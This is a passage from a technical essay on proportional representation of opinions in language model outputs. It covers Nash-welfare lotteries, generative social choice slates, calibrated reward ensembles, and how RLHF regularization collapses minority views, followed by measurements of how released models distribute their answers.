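| 0.40 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
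| 0.51 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The minority's favorite drops from 40 percent to nothing as *v* passes 0.5. Above that point both groups prefer *c* to a coin flip between *a* and *b*, so both benefit from replacing 40 points of *a* and 40 points of *b* with 80 points of *c*. Neither group's expected value jumps, but what users read changes almost completely. A small error in estimating *v* could therefore have a large effect on the model's answers but little effect on how well they serve people.

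The same condition implies that the Nash optimum is always in the core. Suppose a group with a share *s* of the population had a complaint using some lottery *q*. Every member's ratio U_i(*q*)/U_i(*p*) would be at least 1/*s*, and at least one member's would be higher. The average over the whole population would then exceed *s* × 1/*s*, or 1, which the condition rules out. In *Fair mixing* (2017), Haris Aziz, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin study the case where people either approve or disapprove of each answer. If all members of a group approve of the same answer, the Nash optimum gives each member an answer they approve of with a probability that, averaged over the group, is at least the group's share of the population.

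These guarantees depend on what counts as a value of zero. If every answer were worth 1 more to everyone, the best lottery over *a* and *b* alone would be 80/20 instead of 60/40.

They also require more than rankings, since the ballots in the example look the same whether *c* is worth 0.8 or 0.1. Soroush Ebadian and colleagues measure the resulting loss in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022). With *m* answers, every rule that uses only rankings can fall short of the best Nash welfare, taken as a geometric mean, by a factor of at least ½ log₂ *m*. For the core, they prove that no such rule can guarantee a limit below ⅛ log₂ *m* on the factor by which groups could improve on its lottery. With a thousand answers, these bounds are about 5 and 1.25. The loss grows slowly with *m*, and some rule achieves the slowest possible rate of growth.

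Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, object to any measure of representation based on how much people value the outcomes. They imagine one child who always gets the second-best seat in a car while another alternates between the front seat and the worst one. Both may be equally satisfied on average, but only one ever sits in front. They prefer to measure a person's decision share, which is the total probability of that person's favorite answers. Maximizing Nash welfare can reduce that share to zero. For example, if one person values two answers at 1 and 0.99 and another values them at 0 and 1, the Nash optimum always gives the second answer, so the first person's decision share is zero.

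Caiata and colleagues define a second core using decision shares instead of values, and prove that maximizing the product of decision shares always produces a lottery in it. When everyone has a single favorite, that lottery is random dictatorship. In simulations of 7,776 artificial groups, the rule sacrificed little total value or equality. It sacrifices more in the compromise example, where the majority gets 0.6 instead of 0.8 and the minority gets half of what it could have. The rule is also sensitive to ties, giving *c* no probability when everyone values it at 0.99 and all the probability when everyone values it at 1.

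### Building a core lottery one token at a time

To apply these theorems to text, a developer has to know how much each person values each possible statement. Carter Blair and Kate Larson, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, obtain these values from language models. Participants write their opinions on an issue, and the researchers prompt a model with each person's text and ask it to write from the same point of view. They take the person's value for a statement to be the probability that the model, given this prompt, would write it word for word.

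1. A base model, which has everyone's opinions in its prompt, proposes a few likely tokens at each point. Following every proposal produces a tree in which each complete path is a statement.
2. Each personal model gives a probability to every token on every path. Multiplying these along a path gives the person's value for the statement.
3. A standard optimization program finds the lottery over statements with the highest Nash welfare.
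4. The researchers convert this lottery into token-by-token probabilities, which reproduce it exactly, so the final policy is also in the core.

Blair and Larson illustrate the method with two people who disagree about energy.

| "We should..." | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
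| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both people value the diverse portfolio statement most, so it gets all the probability. Without that statement, the best lottery would give the solar statement about 31 percent and the nuclear statement 69 percent. The nuclear statement gets more because the solar supporter values it 41 percent as much as the solar statement, while the nuclear supporter values the solar statement only 23 percent as much as the nuclear one.

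The researchers tested the guarantee on simulated people and artificial trees with three options at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible statements. For each group, they computed the largest factor by which the group could raise all its members' values using its own share of probability. Under the Nash policy, this factor stayed at 1, meaning no gain, however polarized the people were. Under a policy that maximized total value, groups could gain a lot, and under a uniform lottery, their possible gain grew with polarization. The test confirms the theorem, but it can't show whether the values match what people want.

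Evidence on that question is weaker. Blair and Larson used the opinions of 42 people on abortion, each of whom had rated five statements. Statements to which the personal model gave a higher probability tended to get higher ratings. The correlation grew as the model saw more of the person's text, but the researchers describe it as somewhat low even with the full text. They also averaged over tokens in this test, so long statements were not penalized. The core policy instead multiplies the token probabilities, so twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each divide a statement's value by about a million. The lottery could therefore easily favor a short, blunt statement over a careful one that everyone would prefer.

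Their experiments on generating text from real opinions produced a single statement instead of a lottery. They looked for the statement with the highest likelihood under the least satisfied person's model, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On three issues, a search that kept the four best partial statements at each step averaged a perplexity of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for statements from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism. The search's lead isn't surprising, because it was designed to optimize nearly the same quantity.

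In another experiment on five issues, GPT-4.1 stood in for each person and ranked the statements from six methods. The best of fifty ordinary drafts had an average worst rank of 3.33, while the search had 5.07. None of these single statements has a core guarantee, and Blair and Larson didn't test the core lottery on real opinions.

The main obstacle to doing so is the size of the tree. Even with only two options per token, a 50-token statement has about 10^15 possible versions, and the optimization has to consider all of them. Blair and Larson propose choosing blocks of several tokens at a time, which shrinks the tree. The core guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, and they prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large. If everyone values a missing statement at 0.9 and the remaining ones at 0.01, the resulting lottery is still in the core of the smaller tree.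 Similarly, if *c* never enters the tree in the compromise example, the 60/40 lottery is in the core. The base model that proposes the branches therefore strongly influences the result.

### Proportions within a slate

A lottery is proportional across draws. Researchers have also put the proportions inside a single response, or in the reward functions that guide training.

| Proportional across | What one user receives | What the method needs to know |
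|---|---|---|
| Draws | One statement, chosen at random | How much each person values each statement |
| A slate | Several statements together | How well each statement captures each person's view |
| Reward functions | Depends on how the developer uses them | What share of people prefers each response in a pair |

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to summarize many people's opinions in a slate of *k* statements. Its guarantee, balanced justified representation, requires a way to assign the *n* participants to the statements in equal numbers (up to rounding). There must be no group of at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. If a group that large would all rate some statement at or above the level, at least one member must rate their assigned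 statement that high too, but the rest need not.

The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round, it finds the statement and the group of *n*/*k* remaining people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It then adds the statement to the slate and removes the group. Suppose some group has a complaint about the final slate, and consider the first round that removes one of its members. The whole group was still present when that round began, so the procedure could have chosen the statement the group wanted. Everyone removed in that round must therefore rate the chosen statement at least as highly as the level in the complaint. This includes the group's own member, so the group has no complaint after all.

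The number of statements on a slate determines whether a compromise appears. With 100 people and the values from the compromise example, a slate of one contains only *c*. A slate of two contains *a*, which represents 50 members of the majority, and *c*, which represents everyone else. A slate of five has three statements for *a* and two for *b*, matching the first-choice shares.

The theorem assumes that a model can perfectly predict ratings and find the best possible statement. The model may also have to read many opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, with *n* people and a slate of *k* statements, no procedure can guarantee the property if the model reads at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people's opinions at a time, which is 16 of 100 for a slate of five. The proof uses contrived preferences. When preferences have limited complexity, random samples whose size doesn't depend on *n*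 are enough to succeed with high probability.

In August 2024 the researchers tried the procedure with GPT-4o on 100 US residents' views about abortion. It predicted ratings on a seven-point scale with an average error of 0.93. Three of the five statements it produced were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked another 100 people to rate the statements and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of them said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally."

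The procedure explains only part of this result, because five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to one ordinary prompt reached 78. The procedure's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for groups with a complaint, using each slate's statements as alternatives to the other's. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the ordinary one, both below the 20 needed for a violation.

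A reader of a slate can mistake equal space for equal support. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025) by Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia, gives each statement a cost, such as its length, and limits the total. The number of people assigned to a statement must be proportional to its cost. If 60 of 100 people hold one view and 40 hold the opposite, a 100-word summary would give about 60 words to the majority view and 40 to the minority view.

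### Proportions across reward functions

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit an ensemble of weighted reward functions instead of a single one for everybody. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function and draw one of the models at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities. The developer could also show the models' responses together or match a model to each user.

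Pairwise shares don't determine first-choice shares, so this guarantee doesn't determine the final mix of answers. In the compromise example, an ensemble could give 60 percent of the weight to the ranking *acb* and 40 percent to *bca*, just like the population. It could also give 40 percent to *bac*, 40 percent to *cab* and 20 percent to *acb*. Both ensembles match every pairwise share. If each model always gives its own top answer, the first ensemble produces *a* 60 percent of the time and *b* 40 percent, while the second produces *a* only 20 percent of the time and *b* and *c* 40 percent each. The second lottery gives the majority an expected value of 0.52, less than the 0.6 it could secure with its own share of the probability, so it isn't in the core.

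Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble of reward functions can come close to calibration. As in an opinion poll, we can draw *k* annotators at random and give each one's preferences equal weight. The expected squared error on any pair is then at most 1/(4*k*), so twenty-five reward functions are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with all the pairwise shares known.

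They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions with extreme views without losing much calibration. But the bound is weak on divided questions, because a function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best single function does. If even the best function disagrees with people 37 percent of the time, few functions can disagree twice as often.

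In practice, the researchers train one reward model on the annotators' vote shares, then train each later model on the remaining error. The method needs several votes on each pair, but many datasets record only the majority's choice. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function that picks a winner for each pair. Such a function is easy to beat when people are divided. On a 63/37 split, which is the average in one of the datasets, always picking the majority's choice gives a squared error of 0.137. Two equally weighted reward functions that disagree on every pair would have an error of 0.017 without having learned anything about the annotators.

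## Theorems about what preference training does to a split of opinion

RLHF can change a split of opinion both when the developer fits rewards to the annotators' comparisons and when further training shifts the model's probabilities toward answers with high rewards.

### How the reward model ranks answers

Developers usually fit rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* has a reward r(*y*), and that the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* is

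P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero between two rewards means an even split, and a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405, means a 60/40 split. The split depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

Real preferences seldom fit this formula exactly, and the developer settles for the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. Suppose we know every pairwise share and can give each answer any reward we like. Raising r(*y*) improves the fit if the model underestimates how often *y* wins on average, and worsens it if the model overestimates this. At the best fit the two averages are equal:

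average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z),

where *z* is a random answer from the pool of candidates. The right side is the Borda score of *y*. The left side is the same increasing function of r(*y*) for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

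For the five voters choosing a color, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Contest | Actual share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fit matches every color's average share even though it gets every contest wrong. Red's two shares add up to 140 points in both columns, and blue's add up to 120. To reproduce these averages, the model has to turn red's loss to blue into a win.

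The outcome also depends on how the developer records the votes. Many pipelines keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins both its contests, so the same five voters would now produce a reward model that favors blue.

The Borda theorem assumes an ideal reward model that can set each response's reward freely. A real one can't, because it scores all responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It shows that in some populations, every annotator prefers one response to another, but the fitted model scores the other one higher.

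### Why maximizing a reward ignores a 49 percent minority

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer the first of two answers, and the reward model captures this perfectly. The gap between the rewards is ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the model gives the first answer with probability *p*, its expected reward is the second answer's reward plus 0.04*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. A gap of 4 or 0.0004 would lead to the same policy.

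Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the general version in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If the objective contains only reward, the best policy always chooses an answer with the highest reward. They call this result almost trivial, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. But it means that a better reward model can't preserve the minority's answer. If the 49 percent's answer keeps any probability after complete training, that is due to regularization, a term in the objective that favors something other than reward.

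### One formula for regularized training

Two regularizers cover the main methods. The first is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The second is the average log-probability of the model's answers under the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. With weights α and β, the developer maximizes

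Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − α(log π(y) + 1) + β log π_ref(y) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α).

For any α above zero the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

Standard RLHF uses a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y). A KL penalty with weight β therefore gives the same weight, β, to two regularizers: the policy's entropy, H(π), and the sum, which favors answers that are likely under the reference model. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward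 model, has the same optimum as standard RLHF. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proposed letting the two weights differ and called the method soft preference learning.

With two answers, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds, raised to the power β/α, by the odds among annotators, raised to the power 1/α. The table applies it to a 60/40 split of opinion.

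| Method | α | β | Reference split | Trained split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 1 | 1 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50/50 | 98/2 |
| Standard RLHF | 1 | 1 | 80/20 | 86/14 |
| Standard RLHF | 1 | 1 | 20/80 | 27/73 |
| Standard RLHF | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80/20 | 99.6/0.4 |
| Soft preference learning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80/20 | 94/6 |
| Soft preference learning | 1 | 0.1 | 80/20 | 63/37 |
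| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | any | 60/40 |

Standard RLHF reproduces the split only in the first row, where the reference model is indifferent and β is exactly 1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to a power between 10 and 100. With an indifferent reference model, a β of 0.1 turns an 80/20 split into 99.9999 percent against 0.0001 percent. A β of 0.01 turns even 51/49 into 98/2, and the minority answer in a 60/40 split would appear about once in 4 × 10^17 responses. These figures assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

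The reference model is the other source of distortion. In the fourth row, it gives the minority's answer such a high starting probability that this answer stays ahead after training. Answers with higher Borda scores gain more relative to their starting probabilities, but they don't always end up more probable. If annotators also favor familiar-sounding text, a tendency called typicality bias, the reward reinforces some of the reference model's biases and increases the distortion.

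Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever its reward, and one that starts close to zero needs an enormous reward to become likely. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference between the two was much less lopsided.

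This probably overstates the problem for opinions. Much of the imbalance may come from differences in length, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment compared single strings instead of whole positions. The theoretical point still holds. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias remains if the developer replaces the KL penalty with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not change the target of training.

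*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability after training. The probability does stay positive, but it can be so small, say 0.0001 percent, that nobody asking the question could tell it from zero.

### What preference matching matches

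Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularizer that would make the trained policy equal e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^(r) over all answers. They call this preference matching. Suppose the objective adds some function R(π(y)) to each answer's reward. At the optimum,

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) + λ = 0.

If the policy matches, then r(*y*) equals log π(*y*) plus a constant, and the condition becomes (π R)′ = −log π + constant. Integrating gives

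R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constant C₁ does not affect which policy is best. The term C₂/π doesn't either, because it averages to C₂ times the number of answers under any policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy, so the entropy weight must be exactly 1 and the reference model must drop out.

With two answers, the method reproduces the annotators' split. With three or more, it reproduces the fitted model's choice probabilities, which may poorly predict what people would choose from the full list. The example of the five voters shows how much the two can differ.

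| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Preference matching | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1, indifferent reference | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Reward maximization | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Preference matching keeps more variety than RLHF here, but it reverses the order of red and blue and gives green one response in nine, even though everybody ranks green below red. Slocum and colleagues derive first-choice shares, weighted by the reference model, for more than two answers, but only by assuming that choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. That assumption can hold when everyone has the same tastes plus some random noise, but it usually fails when the population is made up of camps with fixed and conflicting rankings.

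Even with two answers, a 60/40 result could reflect two camps, or it could be noise from people who are all unsure and pick the first answer 60 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority somewhat would correct mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

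Soft preference learning offers a compromise. Its optimum is the standard RLHF policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so the ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time and can change which response is most likely. For example, if a model gives the complete answer "no" with probability 0.4 and otherwise begins with "yes," followed by one of two endings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then "no" is the most likely response, at 0.40 against 0.36 for "yes" with the first ending. At a token temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.31 and 0.48, so "yes" with the first ending becomes the most likely response. A temperature of 0.5 on whole responses gives 0.46 and 0.37, so "no" remains the most likely.

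Slocum and colleagues describe the result at α = 1 as proportional representation, though the reference model still has some influence. With β at 0.1, an 80/20 reference model moves a 60/40 split only to 63/37. In their experiments, a setting between standard RLHF and full proportionality worked best, because moving further toward proportionality eventually lowered the quality of the text.

### How near-duplicate wordings change the result

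Paraphrases can change which answer has the highest Borda score, just as adding green did. Suppose the five voters see four wordings of "red," which they like equally well, along with one of "blue" and one of "green." Each red wording gets 50 percent against each of the other three, 40 percent against blue and 100 percent against green, for an average of 58 percent. Blue gets 60 percent against each of its five opponents. Blue now has the highest reward, although no voter's preferences have changed and the only new candidates are paraphrases of "red."

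Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and coauthors that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded area get small weights, so adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards. This guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between two texts. A measure based on shared words would place "I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban" close together, and so treat the two sides of a debate as near-copies.

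Preference matching has the same weakness as the cap rule, so it can give the wrong shares even when the rewards fit every comparison exactly. If the minority's answer in a 60/40 split has ten equally popular wordings and the majority's has one, the majority's answer gets only 1.5/(1.5 + 10), or 13 percent.

Standard RLHF doesn't have this second problem, because weighting by the reference model's probabilities corrects for the number of wordings, even though it distorts the split of opinion. If the reference model divides a position's probability among *k* wordings with equal rewards, their trained probabilities add up to what the position would have had with a single wording. In the general formula, splitting a position into *k* equally likely wordings multiplies its weight by k^(1 − β/α). This factor is 1 for standard RLHF, *k* for preference matching, and about 8 for soft preference learning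 with α = 1, β = 0.1 and ten wordings.

Plain preference matching has no reference model, so it also gives some probability to every string of tokens, and most strings are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, the model stopped producing readable text. Their conditional version applies the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. Among the responses above the threshold, the policy matches the reward model exactly. But a threshold on whole responses favors short ones, so a position that takes a paragraph to explain could fall below it however it is worded.

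### Nash learning as a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback avoids rewards altogether. It trains a policy to play a version of the margin game that defines maximal lotteries, in which the payoff is the chance that a random person prefers the policy's answer to its opponent's:

P(π over π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(z) · P(y over z).

If ties count as half, each pairwise margin is 2P − 1. Rescaling a game's payoffs this way doesn't change any player's best strategy, so the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and show that it still holds when the data record only which answer people picked, provided that indifferent people pick at random.

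At 51/49, Nash learning therefore gives the majority's answer every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small Gemma 2 model on 2,048 simulated comparisons between two colors. The population was split three to two, and the model gave nearly all the probability to the majority's color. When preferences among three colors formed a symmetric cycle, their method gave each color about a third of the probability, whereas RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

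In practice, developers add a KL penalty to Nash learning as well. The best reply to an opponent's policy π′ is then proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y over π′)/β), and at equilibrium both players use the same policy. With two answers and a reference model that gives them equal probability, the odds of the first answer are e^((p − 0.5)/β), where *p* is its pairwise share. At β = 0.25 this is close to mirroring. A 60/40 split stays at 60/40, and 90/10 becomes 83/17. At β = 0.01 the policy gives an answer with a 60 percent share more than 99.99 percent of the time.

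### The limits of changing the game's payoffs

A developer could also try to protect minorities by changing the payoffs. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace each pairwise share *t* with Ψ(*t*) for some function Ψ. They prove that the game always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if the payoff for losing a contest is lower than for a tie and the payoff for winning is at least as high as for a tie. Most natural payoffs satisfy this condition, including the share itself and its log-odds, so with any of these the game always selects an answer that 51 percent of people prefer to each alternative.

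Their impossibility theorem covers the remaining payoffs. Suppose a target policy gives every answer a positive probability, and the payoff between two different answers is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pairwise share determines this ratio. Suppose also that an answer's payoff against itself is a constant, and that neither the function nor the constant depends on the number of answers. Then no choice of function and constant makes the target the game's only equilibrium for every possible target.

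The proof by Shi and colleagues starts from the fact that if the target is the unique equilibrium, its payoff must be the same against every opposing answer. They then take five or more answers, shift a little probability from one to another and require the payoffs to stay equal. No smooth function meets that requirement for all targets.

A payoff that breaks the rules shows what information is missing. Let answer *i* earn −π*(j)/π*(i) against a different answer *j*, where π* is the target, and *n* − 1 against itself, where *n* is the number of answers. For a 60/40 target the payoffs are:

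| | Against the first answer | Against the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | −0.67 |
| Second answer | −1.5 | 1 |

A policy that mixes the answers 60/40 earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 against the first answer and −0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0 against the second. Any other mix loses to one of them, so 60/40 is the only solution. But if there is a third answer, the diagonal payoff has to rise from 1 to 2. The developer therefore needs to know how many answers there are. For free text, that number is enormous and depends on what counts as a separate answer.

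The theorem rules out a simple repair to Nash learning, but adding entropy to a reward still achieves matching whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### Competing explanations of collapse

Papers from 2026 disagree about which part of the objective causes the problem. Most study reasoning or search problems with several correct solutions, but the mathematics also applies to opinions.

*ARMOR* (2026) attributes the loss of minority answers to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual reverse KL averages over the new policy's answers, so an answer that has become rare barely affects it. Moving from a 60/40 reference to 100/0 gives a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, before multiplying by β. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, and is infinite for the same move. When the researchers raised β, reverse KL fell sharply but forward KL fell much more slowly, which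 suggests that the policy stayed close to the reference model on the answers it produced most often while losing others. Their remedy is to include anchor samples that the current policy didn't generate.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the limits of the network. The formula for the regularized optimum assumes that the model can represent any distribution, but a real model may be able to represent only imperfect ones. Suppose one reachable policy is varied, gives valid answers 98 percent of the time and has a KL of 0.1 from the reference. Another repeats a single answer, is valid 99 percent of the time and has a KL of 3. The repetitive policy scores higher once β drops below about 0.003. If β is small enough, the policy with more valid answers scores higher, even if its answers are much less varied.

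A third account holds that the pursuit of expected reward is itself the cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the probabilities during training. Let *a*(i) be the reward of answer *i* minus the policy's current average reward. Under idealized gradient training,

d/dt log(p(i)/p(j)) = p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j).

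Each answer's update is multiplied by its probability, so a common answer gets a larger update than a rare one with the same advantage. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first one's update is 0.10 and the second one's is 0.06, so the first one's lead grows even though they are equally good. Without the bad answer, both advantages would be zero and neither probability would change.

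This explains why training can lose variety among equally good answers. The optimum alone doesn't explain it, because any mix of those answers is optimal. But Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable regardless of entropy regularization. Adding entropy changes the objective to one with a single optimum, in which every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, which fits the formula. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also supports this weaker claim. In planning problems, variety kept falling without a KL penalty. When the starting model was already capable, a penalty preserved some variety but reduced accuracy on the training tasks.

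Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each reward by the current probability of its answer. This gives the same update as maximizing Σ r(i) log p(i), the objective for training a model on text in which answer *i* appears in proportion to r(*i*). With nonnegative rewards, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Rewards apply to outcomes rather than strings, so ten wordings of one position split a single share of probability, as long as the developer can sort responses by position.

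The method doesn't work for opinions if it uses Bradley-Terry rewards directly, because these have no natural zero and probabilities proportional to them are arbitrary. In the 60/40 example, rewards of 0.405 and 0 would produce a 100/0 split. Adding 1 to both gives 58/42, and adding 10 gives 51/49, although all three pairs describe the same preferences. To recover the 60/40 split, the developer would have to use e^r or the vote shares themselves as rewards. Rare views are also hard to preserve, because the method estimates each answer's probability from a small group of sampled responses. In a group of eight, a view with a probability of 2 percent is absent 85 percent of the time, and an absent answer gets no boost.

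## Measurements of how released models spread their answers

The formula for regularized training implies that, at common settings, a model will almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. But a released model has gone through several stages of training, often on private data, so researchers can't use the formula to calculate how concentrated its answers are. They have to measure this, and the result depends a good deal on how they question the model.

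### Counting answers, reading probabilities and asking for percentages

The most direct method is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. This works on any model and measures what users receive, but it has sampling error. With 100 calls, an answer whose true probability is 40 percent will usually appear between 30 and 50 times. Many opinion studies also use personas. They tell the model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, income and party, make one call for each of a hundred personas, and pool the answers.

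A researcher can instead read the probabilities that the network gives to the next token. If the options are labeled A to D, a single call gives the probability of each letter, with no sampling error. Researchers usually ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1, which hides how often the model would have started its answer with something else. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, preferred free-text answers because the order of the options also affects the letters' probabilities. Some current commercial models don't provide token probabilities.

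Asking the model what percentage of the public would choose each option takes the least compute, but its estimates may not match how often it gives each answer itself.

Noise in the human data matters too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) simulates about 100 respondents per question but estimates the human distributions from the full surveys, so only the model's distributions come from a small sample.

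### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset that many later studies rely on. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers read the token probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale. If every person answers "a great deal," a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores as more similar than one that always answers "not at all," although the total variation distance is 1 for both models.

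On most topics, the models' answers were about as far from the US public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are from each other. Models tuned on human feedback were further away than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Between OpenAI's base model davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003, similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.705 for political moderates, from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal people, and most of all for very conservative people, from 0.772 to 0.661. The tuned model's answers were therefore further left. They were also less varied, and put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent. Telling the models to answer as members of a group brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's.

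Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately, since an exact match with US opinion may not be desirable. A large distance between a model's answers and survey responses shows that the model doesn't mirror the public, but not whether it should, which is a moral question.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang, Kim and Lee's *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) reports a very simple test of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, and made 200 separate calls at temperature 1. All 200 answers were A. A program that followed the instruction would produce that result about once in 10^31 sets of 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, all 200 answers were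 B, so the instruction changed only which answer the model gave every time.

GPT-4o was also bad at picking random numbers. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent. For the same reason, it didn't help to have the model write down a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

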